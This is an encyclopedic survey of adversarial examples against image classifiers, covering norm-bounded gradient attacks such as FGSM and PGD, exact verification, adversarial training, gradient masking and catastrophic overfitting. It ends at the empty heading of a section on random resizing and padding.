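# Adversarial training and randomisation as defences against norm-bounded gradient attacks, and their limits

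## Adversarial examples, norm limits and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a trained model misclassifies it, while its true class stays the same. In the standard case, every pixel of a photograph is changed by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives it a wrong label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes their method, they searched for the image closest to the original that the network would put in a chosen wrong class. The same altered image often fools networks with a different architecture or different training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy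 (2014) took this as a sign of blind spots in the training methods.

Adversarial examples are a security concern because people who write spam or malware have an incentive to evade classifiers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give another reason to study them in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. A system that fails on one input in a billion will almost certainly pass a million random tests, but an attacker who searches for the failure may find it. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report that there were more than 3,000 papers on the topic by 2020. Two common defences in that literature are training the model on adversarial examples and adding randomness when it classifies. Researchers developed and tested both mainly against attackers who follow the model's gradients and keep each altered input within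 a fixed distance of the original, so any result has to be interpreted in light of those two restrictions.

### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Without one, nobody can refute a claim of robustness, because any successful attack might fall outside what the defender meant to cover. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. In malware detection, the attacker only wants malicious files to be classified as harmless.

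A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or attacks a substitute model and hopes that the result transfers. There are many levels of access in between, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, random numbers used at test time, and the right to query the model. The usual rule, known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle, is to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The rule still allows small secrets. Carlini and colleagues accept a defence that draws fresh random numbers for each classification, provided the attacker knows their distribution. They reject one that adds the same secret vector to every output, since an attacker could recover the vector by subtraction.

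That leaves the changes themselves. Most work on images limits their size with a norm, a measure of the length of a vector. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format of the much-used CIFAR-10 dataset, consists of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table applies four common measures to two changes of such an image. (The l_0 count is not strictly a norm, but the field treats it as one.)

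| Measure | What it adds up | All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of values changed | 3,072 | 1 |
| l_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |
| l_2 | Euclidean length | 1.74 | 1 |
| l_inf | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |

Which of two changes is larger can depend on the norm, so a robustness figure means little unless the norm is known. The limit on the size of a change is called epsilon (ε), and the set of all inputs within distance ε of the original is called the norm ball. Under l_inf the ball is a box, in which each pixel can move up or down by up to ε independently of the others.

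The most common setting is l_inf with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this allows a shift of up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Croce and colleagues used it for CIFAR-10, along with ε = 0.5 under l_2, and halved the l_inf limit to 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs. These limits are meant to be too small to change an image's true class. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. This objection matters more when a detector stands in front of the classifier than when the aim is to measure the classifier's own worst-case behaviour. Carlini and colleagues defend norm limits on the grounds that a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail outside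 them too, though they accept that a model that resists attacks within the limits may still fail against realistic ones.

### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced the weakness to the way small changes add up in sums with many terms. For example, a classifier might multiply each of the 3,072 values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, add up the results, and choose the class by the sign of the total. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 per value can raise each value that has a positive weight and lower each value that has a negative weight. Changing one value by the full 8/255 raises the total by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 raises it by about 0.96.

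If the moves keep the same size but have random signs, most of them cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.0003 times the square root of 3,072, or about 0.017. The chosen change pushes a picture across the boundary from 0.9 on the correct side, but random noise would do so only if its shift were more than fifty standard deviations from the mean.

The gap between the aligned and random shifts widens with image size, because the aligned shift grows with the number of values n and the random one only with its square root. For 3,072 values the ratio is 55; for the 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input it is 388. A model can therefore tolerate random noise and still be vulnerable to attack. This example uses a linear model, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear, since designers make training easier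 by choosing components that behave almost linearly.

### From one gradient step to many

That argument leads directly to an attack. Training lowers a loss L, a number that is high when the model gives the true class a low probability. An attacker wants to raise it. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so that g_i tells how fast the loss rises as value i rises. For a small change δ,

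L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g_1 δ_1 + g_2 δ_2 + … + g_n δ_n.

Under an l_inf limit each δ_i may take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the others do. Each term is therefore largest when δ_i = ε · sign(g_i), where it equals ε|g_i|. The whole sum then reaches ε times the l_1 norm of the gradient, and no other point in the ball can beat that on the straight-line approximation. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

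x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y)),

with y the true label. It costs a single gradient computation. (Under an l_2 limit the same reasoning gives a step of length ε along the gradient itself.)

For logistic regression, FGSM finds an l_inf change that raises the loss as much as possible within the limit, because the loss depends on the input only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a logistic regression model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits of MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten numerals, had an error rate of 89.4% under attack.

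In a deep network the gradient at x describes the loss well only near x. Further out the surface bends, and a full-length step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and computes a new gradient after each:

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇_x L(x^t, y)) ).

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the norm ball with the nearest point in it. For l_inf, projection clips each value to within ε of its original and to the valid range of 0 to 1. For l_2, it scales any change longer than ε down to length ε.

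If the step size α is too small, the search runs out of steps before it makes much progress, and if α is too large, the values jump from one edge of the box to the other. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a training attack on CIFAR-10 that took seven steps of 2 levels each under a limit of 8. A value could travel 14 levels in all, enough to go from the centre to the edge and turn back if the gradient changed sign.

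Because the loss has many separate peaks inside the ball, the attacker starts from a random point in it rather than from the original image, and may repeat the search from new points, called random restarts. The attack succeeds if any run does. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights. These results support their conjecture that no attacker who uses only gradients will do much better than PGD, but the conjecture does not cover attackers who use other methods.

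An adversarially trained network's accuracy still falls when the attacker uses more steps or more starting points. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", the CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, with 40 PGD steps per run, accuracy fell from 93.2% with one starting point to 90.4% with twenty.

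### Attacks with less information, and exact search

FGSM and PGD are first-order attacks, which search using the values and gradients of a loss. A zeroth-order attack uses only output values. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used a method called SPSA, which draws a random pattern of +1s and −1s, moves the image slightly along the pattern and slightly against it, and compares the two losses. The difference gives the slope in that direction. The attack averages over many patterns to estimate the gradient, then steps and projects much as PGD does. An attacker who sees only the final label can start from an image that the model already gets wrong and move along the decision boundary towards the original, but this takes many more queries. Mądry and colleagues also count transfer from a substitute model as zeroth-order,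 since the target itself supplies no gradient.

These attacks use less information than PGD, so they should do worse. When they do better, the likely reason is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients no longer help an attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

For a given image, exact search returns either an adversarial example or a proof that the ball contains none. Most such methods exploit the ReLU, a common network unit that passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. Once every ReLU is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and an ordinary linear solver can solve the problem. But with n units there may be 2^n linear problems to check, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that the task is NP-complete. The Reluplex solver handled networks of 300 ReLUs by delaying the split into separate cases for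 as long as possible.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, got much further by first identifying the units that cannot change state anywhere in the ball. Only the remaining, "unstable" units need a binary variable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 were unstable at ε = 0.1, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. After PGD training, the same architecture had 546 unstable units and the solver took 136 seconds.

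Neural network verification still cannot handle most modern image models. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call it an open problem. The competition's vision transformers, a current type of image network, had two or three layers and a clean accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was 1/255, an eighth of the usual one, and each solver had 100 seconds per image.

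### What a measured accuracy can prove

Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under every allowed change. The gap between them is wide even for models built to close it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found average clean accuracy of 87.49% and average robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255 across 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

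The second of those figures is the accuracy that remains after a standard set of attacks, which may be higher than the robust accuracy just defined. One adversarial example is enough to show that a model is not robust on an image, but an attack can fail to find one that exists. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. The share of images with a valid proof of robustness is a lower bound, because the model may also be robust on images without a proof.

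Tjeng and colleagues could measure the gap between the bounds because, for some small networks, their exact search determined whether each test image had an adversarial example within the norm limit. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies for four MNIST networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different limit.

| ε | Clean accuracy | Left after PGD (upper bound) | Exact robust accuracy | Earlier proof method (lower bound) |
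|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At ε = 0.1, PGD's estimate of robustness was almost exact. At 0.4, it overstated robustness by nearly ten points, and the older proofs understated it by more than thirteen. These are small networks on an easy dataset, so the sizes of the gaps do not carry over to other models, but the direction of the error does. Clean accuracy on a random test set can be too high or too low by chance, but accuracy under attack can only overstate robustness on the same images, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples that exist. Uesato and colleagues concluded that a defence can improve its score by making adversarial examples harder to find, without removing any.

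### Two families of defence

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model while it is learning and trains it on them with their correct labels. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, still rate it the most effective defence in experiments, though it gives no formal guarantees. A randomised defence adds randomness when it classifies, for example by resizing the image by a random amount, adding noise to it, or switching off random parts of the network, so the attacker cannot know the exact computation in advance. One version takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, which yields a proof of robustness. The robustness of the others is hard to measure. The same image may receive different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a new definition, and noisy gradients make standard attacks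 much less effective whether or not the model is more robust. Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers from their leaderboard.

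## From single-step to multi-step adversarial training (2014 to 2017)

Szegedy and colleagues had already tried training on a mixture of altered and unaltered images in 2013, but each altered image took a costly search. FGSM needs only one gradient per image, which made the idea practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their networks to lower the sum

α · L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α) · L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)), y),

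where θ stands for the network's weights. They set α to 0.5, so an image and its attacked version counted equally. The weights change with every update, so the procedure computed new FGSM images against the current weights each time.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained on images with every pixel shifted by ε in a random direction still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, as one would expect if random shifts mostly cancel. Adversarial training also lowered the error on unaltered digits slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, which was part of the reason Goodfellow and colleagues valued it.

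For logistic regression one can write down exactly what this training does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier have weights w and an offset b. The worst allowed change lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the loss under attack is

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

Lowering this loss favours small weights only while the classifier is unsure. Once the score is far from the boundary, the exponential is close to zero and the loss no longer favours small weights. A deep network has no such formula. Training it on FGSM images makes it robust only if FGSM finds a point close to the worst one in the norm ball, and the test that Goodfellow and colleagues reported also used FGSM.

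### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet and a much larger network, Inception v3. They replaced half of each batch of 32 images with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only attacks of that size.

After FGSM training, the network classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 levels. The attack had raised accuracy by twelve points instead of lowering it. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and then adds a simple, predictable pattern to the image. A network that sees enough of these patterns can learn to identify the label from them, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified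 the attacked image correctly when the attack used the true label, but incorrectly when it did not. They found that the 2014 MNIST network had also leaked labels, but only 79 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, too few to stand out among the errors.

To fix this, Kurakin and colleagues switched to an attack that ignores the true label and takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely. With this attack in both training and testing, accuracy at 16 levels rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 0.8 points. Attacked images no longer scored above clean ones. Against the iterative version of the same attack, however, the trained network was only 1.5% accurate at 16 levels, compared with 0.7% for an undefended one. Training on iterative examples as well did not help, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

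They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly. Of the FGSM images that fooled one Inception v3 network, 56% also fooled a second one with different starting weights, compared with 13% for the iterative least-likely attack. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore do best with single-step attacks, which the network appeared to resist.

### Gradient masking

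Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this comfort was misplaced. Training against a single-step attack amounts to the problem

min over θ of the average of L(θ, x + δ_FGSM(x, θ), y).

The weights determine both how the network classifies the attacked image and, through the gradient, what that image looks like. The average loss can therefore be low either because no point in the ball has a high loss, which is what the defender wants, or because FGSM steps in the wrong direction and misses the high-loss points. The training objective does not distinguish between the two. Tramèr and colleagues called the second solution a degenerate minimum and found it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256 for that network and for an ordinary Inception v3. Both misclassify 22.0% of unaltered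 images.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 and transferred | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

As expected, attacks on the ordinary network work better with its own gradient than with another network's, and two gradient steps work better than a random step followed by one gradient step. Both results reverse for the adversarially trained network. An attacker who knows nothing about its weights and uses another network's gradient does better than one who uses the trained network's gradient, and a random first step works better than a gradient step.

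This is gradient masking. The loss surface had become sharply curved close to each image, so the slope at the image was a poor guide to the slope further out. The average cosine similarity between the directions of the single-step and multi-step attacks (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) fell from 0.13 to 0.02. Gradient masking can also arise when the loss becomes flat around each image, which brings the gradient close to zero, but that was not the cause here, because the average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 after adversarial training.

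Label leaking alone does not explain this, because the least-likely attack does not use the true label. Single-step images made on the defended network were also weak against networks that had not been trained on such attacks. They caused a 31.1% error rate on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images made on the ordinary Inception v3. The defended network's gradients were therefore producing weaker attacks, and the network had not just become more robust to strong ones.

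Single-step training can reach a degenerate minimum, where the weights spoil the attack, even though nothing in the procedure steers them towards it. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the sign function has zero slope almost everywhere, so gradient descent treats each FGSM image as fixed and ignores how the attack will change when the weights do. After 2020, when single-step training came back into use, researchers returned to the question of why the weights still end up there.

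### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

In ensemble adversarial training, part of each batch consists of adversarial examples computed on other networks, which were trained beforehand and stay fixed. The network in training can't weaken these examples, because its weights don't influence them. They are still reasonably strong, because adversarial examples often transfer between networks. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues chose at random whether to compute the examples on the network in training or on one of the fixed networks.

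Ensemble adversarial training improved robustness to transferred attacks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defended network with examples made on networks not used in its training. For a larger model, Inception ResNet v2, the worst error rate across these attacks was 27.0%, compared with 34.5% after ordinary single-step adversarial training, while the error rate on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. The model also came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition in which attackers could not see the defences, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Average accuracy was a generous measure, though, since the competition's eventual winner also averaged 95.3% even though some attacks reduced its accuracy to 11.8%.

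Ensemble training gave no added protection against attackers who could see the weights. Iterative attacks and the attack with a random first step produced error rates similar to those of the network in the table. Ensemble training reduced gradient masking (two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by one gradient step), but it did not eliminate adversarial examples.

### The min-max objective

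Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what a robust network should achieve and treated attacks as a means to it:

min over θ of E_(x,y) [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the loss at the worst allowed version of an image, which the attacker tries to find. In the outer minimisation, the defender looks for weights that make this worst loss small on average over the data. The form comes from robust optimisation, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed change can fool the network on it, whatever method the attacker uses. FGSM training fits the same formula but approximates the inner maximum poorly.

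Their training loop replaces that approximation with PGD:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
2. Move each image to a random point in its norm ball.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run PGD for a set number of steps.
4. Keep the resulting images fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step downhill.
5. Discard the attacked images and go on to the next batch.

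On MNIST, Madry et al. ran 40 PGD steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They used one random start per image on each pass over the data, since training makes many passes and each uses a new start. They trained the network only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and Kurakin had also trained on clean ones.

### Danskin's theorem and its gaps

The goal is to lower the worst-case loss φ(θ) = max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). Step 4 needs a justification because it differentiates as though δ were constant, when the worst δ changes with the weights.

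Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, gives conditions under which that is correct. Suppose that L is differentiable in θ, that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ, and that a single δ* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y), with δ* held fixed.

When the weights change slightly, the worst-case point may move slightly too, but this movement doesn't affect the loss to first order, because near a maximum the loss is flat in the directions in which the point can move. This is easy to check for logistic regression, where the worst perturbation is δ* = −yε · sign(w). Holding δ* fixed and differentiating the ordinary loss at x + δ* gives the same gradient as differentiating the worst-case loss formula containing ε‖w‖₁.

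Deep networks violate the conditions in several ways, two of which Mądry and colleagues discuss. First, ReLU units and max-pooling (a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) have kinks, where no derivative exists. These points have zero total volume, and training is unlikely to land exactly on one. The second violation is more serious, because PGD finds a local maximum, while the theorem is about the global one. Mądry and colleagues answer that each local maximum is the global one within some smaller region, so the update lowers the worst loss in that region. That is true, but it guarantees nothing about the rest of the ball. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and relies on good results in practice.

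The argument has another gap when several points tie for the maximum. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows that a step along the gradient raises it. The two claims are equivalent for a smooth function, but the maximum of several functions need not be smooth. Suppose there are two weights, a and b, and two perturbations with losses a + 2b and a − b. At a = b = 0 both losses are zero, so both perturbations are maximisers. The gradient of the first loss is (1, 2), and subtracting t times this gradient, for t > 0, moves the weights to (−t, −2t). The first loss falls to −5t, but the second rises to t, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to t. Lowering a alone would have reduced both losses.

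Latorre and colleagues raised this flaw in 2023. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes their remedy, which computes several adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the weighted average of their gradients that gives the steepest descent. In the example above, adding one third of the first gradient to two thirds of the second, which is (1, −1), gives the safe direction, (1, 0).

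Exact ties may be rare in real networks, but with steps of finite size a near-tie can cause the same problem, and near-ties seem to be common. Mądry and colleagues found many separate, almost equally high maxima of the loss around each image. Nevertheless, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in their experiments. Fresh random starts probably help, because they tend to lead successive passes over the data to different maxima.

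The outer problem can be harder than ordinary training even when the inner maximum is exact. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, studied logistic regression under l_inf attack, where the inner maximum has the formula given earlier. For any ε and any number of steps, they constructed a dataset that the classifier could separate robustly, but on which gradient descent's error stayed above a constant that depended only on ε. Without the attack, large step sizes are known to speed up this kind of training.

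### PGD as a universal first-order adversary

The gaps in the theory matter less if PGD reliably finds points where the loss is close to its maximum. The main evidence that it does is the experiment with 100,000 starting points per image. For both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks, the loss rose quickly in each run and then levelled off, and the final losses included no outliers.

The peaks were about as far apart as two random points in the ball, and the directions from the original image to any two of them were nearly perpendicular. Along a straight line between two peaks, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

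Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient attacker does much better than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD will withstand every first-order attack, which makes PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They compared this with cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. They limited the attacker to gradient information rather than limiting computing time, and defended this choice on the grounds that first-order methods solve nearly all optimisation problems in machine learning.

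The comparison makes the claim look somewhat stronger than it is. A limit on computing time applies to every real attacker, because nobody has unlimited time, but attackers can choose not to rely on gradients. The restarts also show only what one method finds on a few images. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated, much higher peaks might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. Their claim was a well-supported conjecture about one class of attack, but it was still much more definite than those made for earlier defences.

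### Network size and results

Separating whole norm balls takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust networks to need more capacity. On MNIST they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered images well, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. The loss under attack fell as the networks grew.

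"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy of each at ε = 8/255.

| Network | Trained on | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
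| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM rows show label leaking again, with accuracy higher under FGSM than without any attack. PGD reduces accuracy to zero. In the PGD rows, making the network ten times wider added 7.9 points of clean accuracy on this dataset but only 2.1 points against the strongest attack. This makes size a less convincing explanation for why Kurakin and colleagues failed with iterative examples, although ImageNet is a much harder problem.

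Mądry and colleagues called the robustness of their best CIFAR-10 network "still far from satisfactory", and later networks have improved on it. Their MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, had an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 PGD steps from each of 20 starting points. Accuracy was higher under attacks transferred from independently trained copies, at least 95.7% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The group published its code and invited others to break the networks.

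The MNIST result depends partly on the dataset, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust network used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter works as a threshold that removes small changes to dark pixels. Tramèr and colleagues report that rounding each pixel to black or white makes an MNIST network similarly robust without adversarial training, though Mądry and colleagues had no success when they tried to build their network's features in by hand. Thresholding does not offer the same protection for colour photographs. The MNIST network also seemed to tolerate large l_2 changes when tested with PGD, but attacks that did not use gradients later found much smaller changes that fooled it.

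### The return of single-step training

PGD training with seven attack steps takes eight gradient computations per weight update, where ordinary training takes one. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) report that the CIFAR-10 recipe of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days, on the hardware they used for comparison. An earlier shortcut, "free" adversarial training, obtained the gradients for the image and the weights from the same backward pass and repeated each batch several times. It still took more than ten hours.

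Wong and colleagues went back to FGSM but started the attack at a random point in the norm ball before taking a single step. Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar on MNIST, and their network had only 18.0% accuracy under PGD. In Tramèr's version, the random step and the gradient step had equal length, so every pixel ended up either unchanged or at the edge of its range. Wong and colleagues drew the starting point uniformly from the whole ball. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. All rows use the same network and fast training recipe.

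| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
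| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The main result was a network trained with a single-step attack that reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes. Most of the time saved came from using a smaller network, a learning rate that rises and then falls over the run, and half-precision arithmetic. With the same changes, seven-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single-step attack made training just under three times faster. Given more time, PGD training finished more than four points ahead.

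PGD accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and evaluations of single-step training had been misleading since 2014, so Wong and colleagues also applied the exact search of Tjeng and colleagues to small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test images safe for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. At ε = 0.3, the limit used to train both networks, the search was too slow to finish.

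### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. FGSM training first makes a network moderately robust, but the robustness then disappears, often within one pass over the data (an epoch). Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) followed one such run in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so the single step had been finding points with nearly as high a loss as PGD's. The network then fell into something very like the degenerate minimum of Tramèr and colleagues. The simplest precaution is to check PGD accuracy on a few training images during the run and stop when it drops, but this gives up a good deal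 of accuracy, as the second row of the table shows.

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by adding variety, since plain FGSM produces only corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but pushing every result out to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit. They proposed that a random start helps by making the change to the input shorter on average, because the start and the step partly cancel, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average l_2 length of the change matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step and early stopping reached 45.35% robust accuracy, against 45.60% for the random-start version.

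On this account, a random start only postpones the collapse to a larger ε. In their experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255 and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. Their own remedy, GradAlign, is meant to reduce the curvature. It adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at the image and at a random nearby point differ in direction. FGSM is exact if the gradient is the same throughout the ball, so keeping the gradients aligned keeps FGSM accurate. With the penalty, single-step training no longer collapsed at larger ε and came close to ten-step PGD.

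*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the network occasionally begins to overfit, and that random starts help it recover by producing some useful attacks even when the plain gradient is misleading. To support this, the paper removes the random start and runs a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse begins. Training then continues successfully despite several visible dips, while the version with random starts fails permanently after about 15,000 batches.

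Later fixes have not settled the matter. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) lists more than a dozen. Some adjust the step size for each image, some start the attack from the perturbation found in the previous epoch, and many add a penalty to the loss. N-FGSM (2022) uses stronger noise than Wong and colleagues did and does not clip the result to the norm ball. It prevents the collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that random starts work by making perturbations shorter.

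You and Lee left the attack alone and changed the loss. For a given change δ, write d for the difference it makes to the network's raw class scores f(x). They train on

L(f(x)) + d · ∇_f L(f(x)) + ¼‖d‖²,

which is never smaller than the loss at x + δ. The last term penalises any large movement of the scores, including movement that happens not to raise the loss yet. They report better robustness when they add this loss to existing fast methods. The bound holds only at the δ that the attack found, however, so it does not by itself protect against a poor attack.

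Researchers still dispute the cause of catastrophic overfitting in 2026. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, a flaw that makes a model respond to a hidden trigger pattern instead of the image's content. The FGSM pattern would be the trigger, an explanation similar to the one Kurakin and colleagues gave for label leaking ten years earlier. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drifting weights.

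Other work tries to avoid running the attack during training. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use the fact that a ReLU network is a linear map plus a constant as long as no unit switches on or off. They rewrite each layer of ReLUs as a simple matrix that depends on the input. For a network of L layers, this splits the calculation into a part that is the same for every input and a correction that responds to at most L − 1 directions in the input. The ordinary forward pass produces these directions, and training penalises the network for reacting strongly along them.

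They checked on MNIST that the directions matter. Removing them from adversarial changes cut an attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.42%. Training took about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps and matched 40-step PGD training, but only for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's l_2 length. It matched three-step training up to 2%. A typical MNIST digit has a length of about 9, so 2% is roughly 0.2, whereas moving every pixel by the 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues allowed produces a change of length 8.4.

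## Randomised inputs and networks, and the attack that averages over them (2017 to 2022)

PGD training was slow and lowered clean accuracy by several points, and in 2017 researchers were struggling to make adversarial training against iterative attacks work on ImageNet. Randomisation looked like it would take less computation, because a few random operations could protect an already trained network. Three such proposals appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

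### Random resizing and padding

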